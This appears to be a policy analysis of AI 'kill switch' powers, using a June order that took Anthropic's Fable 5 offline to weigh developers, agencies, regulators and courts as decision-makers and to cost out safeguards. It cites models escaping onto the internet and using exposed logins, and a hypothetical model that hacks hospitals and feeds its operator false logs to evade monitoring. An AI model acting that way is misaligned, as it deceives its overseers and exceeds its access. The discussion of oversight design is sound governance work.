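No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next company to receive such a letter would have to obey it or risk criminal penalties by relying on an untested legal argument, and most would obey. So even if Rozenshtein read the law too generously, the government has the power in practice until a court rules against it.

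Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that the kill-switch debate has left three things "dangerously unclear": who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The June order left all three unclear. Lutnick signed the letter, but White House officials and the Treasury secretary had also pressed Amodei. The order was written to cut off foreigners but in practice cut off everyone. Lutnick's letter didn't address when a shutdown is justified.

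On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who would decide whether access could resume, and by what criteria. They also asked whether other public models had the same dangerous ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. He evidently saw no contradiction between giving the government this power and questioning how it had just used it.

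### Developer, agency, regulator or court

Each of the four likely decision-makers has a different weakness.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Risk of political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Knows its own model best, but may not know what a copy is doing elsewhere | Severe, because a shutdown costs it money and customers | Low |
| Security agency | Hours | Has secret intelligence, but may depend on others for technical tests | Gets more blame for an attack than for a needless shutdown | High |
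| Independent regulator | Hours, if it has staff on call | Could compare models from every company | Hires from the industry it regulates | Moderate; depends on who can dismiss its members |
| Court | Hours for a temporary order, months for a final ruling | Relies on the evidence that the parties bring | Low | Low |

Developers are the natural first choice because they already run the controls. But Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. When officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Refusing suited it financially and, if its later tests are right, was also technically reasonable. Outsiders could not have known on 12 June which reason had mattered more, and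 that is the main argument against leaving the decision to developers alone.

A developer may also not know that anything is wrong. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), supporters base their case on the July incident, in which OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. The incident is good evidence that developers need watching, but weaker evidence for a government switch, because officials didn't know about the models either.

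A security agency can act nearly as fast as a company. The Commerce Department issued its order about a day after Jassy's warning. But its main evidence apparently came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and sells AI models of its own. An agency that cannot test a model itself has to trust whoever brings the complaint. A security agency also has a reason to stop models too often, because voters will forget a three-week chatbot shutdown much sooner than an attack on the power grid.

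An independent regulator could employ its own testers and apply one threshold to every company. Amodei had asked for something close to this in an essay days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model based on outside assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1987 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

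Such a body's independence depends on its members' job security. President Trump dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners in June 2025, and a president could put the same pressure on an AI regulator. The regulator would also struggle to hire good testers, because AI companies pay far more than the government does.

Shutdown power is hardest to misuse when courts hold it, but courts are poorly placed to start a shutdown. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider courts the realistic route when private companies will not act voluntarily. In their hypothetical example, a firm licenses a model's weights, adapts the model for cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer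 cannot stop it. A judge could order the data-centre operator to act, but only after someone had found the right building and gathered enough evidence.

Judges are more useful as a check on officials. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting remote access to a model would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone can hear it. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints and usually require a judge to review them promptly. If the courts accepted that argument, Congress could not leave a shutdown entirely to an agency.

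The four could also share the power, each using it at the stage that best suits its strengths. The developer would act first. If it refused, or nobody could reach it, a security agency could order a stop of a few days. Independent testers would examine the evidence during that time, and a judge would have to approve any extension. Under the EU's similar rule on live facial recognition, police can start a search in an emergency but must ask for permission within 24 hours. The United States would still have to create an office for the independent testers, or give an existing one, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre, more protection from the secretary it answers to.

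### A switch that attackers could use

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the House bill in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), arguing that a mandatory switch would create a new security risk. An opinion article in CyberScoop also warns that mandated switches would endanger critical infrastructure. If hospitals and power companies depend on a model, an enemy who can turn it off can disrupt them without attacking each one.

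Much of the risk that an attacker could shut down a model exists already. A company that hosts a model can stop it today, so anyone who takes over the company's administrative accounts can probably stop it too. Under the House bill, officials would send an order and the company's engineers would carry it out. This adds the risk of a forged order, which a company can reduce by taking a few minutes to call back on a number agreed in advance and have two people confirm.

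The objection is much stronger against automatic switches, such as chip licences that expire unless renewed. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could require a new message from the authorities every minute. Even a brief network failure could then stop them all. An order that people carry out is slower, but a failure in the government's own computers wouldn't trigger a shutdown.

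### When stopping does more harm than the fault

Critics of the June order argued that it disarmed defenders without stopping attackers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that similar abilities were already available elsewhere. In a simulated cyberattack by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three. Around the week of the ban, two Chinese companies released capable models that anyone could download.

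Ten tries are too few to rank two models, and Mythos Preview was not Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so the government had good reason to worry about the underlying model, even if this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Even a shutdown that only delays attackers can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their systems. But in June, many defenders lost one of their best tools for making those repairs.

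*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez et al., 2026) recommends choosing the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident. Officials would need to work out where the incident is coming from, who controls the relevant switch and how to check that the measure worked. In June, a narrower order could have required Anthropic to block all security-related requests on Fable 5 until it had a better filter. Teachers and accountants could have kept using the model, and the defenders who eventually got Mythos 5 back could have kept it throughout.

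If officials must find the right graduated measure before they act, the delay could be serious when a model is already attacking a power grid. In such a case, the law could let them start with a broad order and require them to narrow it as they learn more. For a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm, taking a few hours to choose the right measure would usually be worthwhile.

### Silencing a disfavoured company

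Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had banned its contractors from doing business with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. When an order from a second department took Anthropic's newest products offline, many people suspected a connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

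Sacks denied any connection. An administration official also said that no other model on the market needed the same treatment because none had reached Mythos's level. Later events partly support their accounts. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. But that request came before a wide release, while Anthropic received a binding order after it had widely released its model.

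In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's action. She found that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the action as "slim".

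That ruling shows that officials had punished this company unlawfully a few months before the June order, so the fear of abuse has a factual basis. It does not prove that the June order was retaliation, because it concerned a different department and a different law. Court review after the fact can also be too slow. The final judgment came about six months after the Pentagon acted, while the June order lasted 18 days and ended before any judge had ruled on it.

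### What the safeguards cost in speed

Most of the safeguards that critics ask for would not delay an emergency order, because they can apply after it takes effect.

| Safeguard | Objection it meets | Delay before the model stops |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming an order through a second person and a known number | Attackers could forge an order | Minutes |
| Graduated measures | The shutdown may do more harm than the fault | Hours, unless officials may start broadly and narrow the order later |
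| A time limit | A mistaken or abusive order may drag on | None |
| Published reasons | Officials may be targeting one company | None, if they can publish within a few days |
| Review by a judge or independent testers | The evidence may be wrong or the motive political | None if it follows the order; hours or days if it comes first |

A time limit on a shutdown order can prevent unnecessary losses. Suppose a suspected fault would cost the public $50 million a day if real, and shutting the model down costs $5 million a day. If officials think there is a 20% chance that the fault is real, leaving the model on costs an expected $10 million a day, so they should shut it down. After three days of testing, they lower the chance to 2%. Leaving the model on would now cost an expected $1 million a day, so they should turn it back on. A three-day order would have cost $15 million, while an order "until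 further notice" that kept the model off for 19 days would cost $95 million.

A low standard of evidence can be reasonable for the first few days of a shutdown order but unreasonable after that. A short time limit could run out while the danger is still real, perhaps because the company has been slow to hand over evidence. Officials should then be able to renew the order, but only if they show a judge what they have learned since the last one.

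Officials may not be able to publish all their reasons for shutting down a model right away. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggested that the Commerce Department end the speculation by describing the threat, the steps needed to fix it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. A full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, so some of it would have to stay secret until the developer had repaired the model. But officials could immediately publish the type of danger, the test they had applied and whether they had applied it to other companies' models. If they don't publish at least that, "cybersecurity" can become what Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, calls "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices".

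Requiring a judge's approval before any shutdown would give the strongest protection against abuse, but it is the only safeguard here that could lead to deaths. A judge might need only an hour or two to approve an order against a known company, but that could be too long if a model were shutting down hospitals' computers. The delay would do little harm in a case like Fable 5's, where the company was responsive and nobody had reported an attack. Congress could therefore let officials act first only when harm is under way or about to begin, and require a judge's approval beforehand in every other case.
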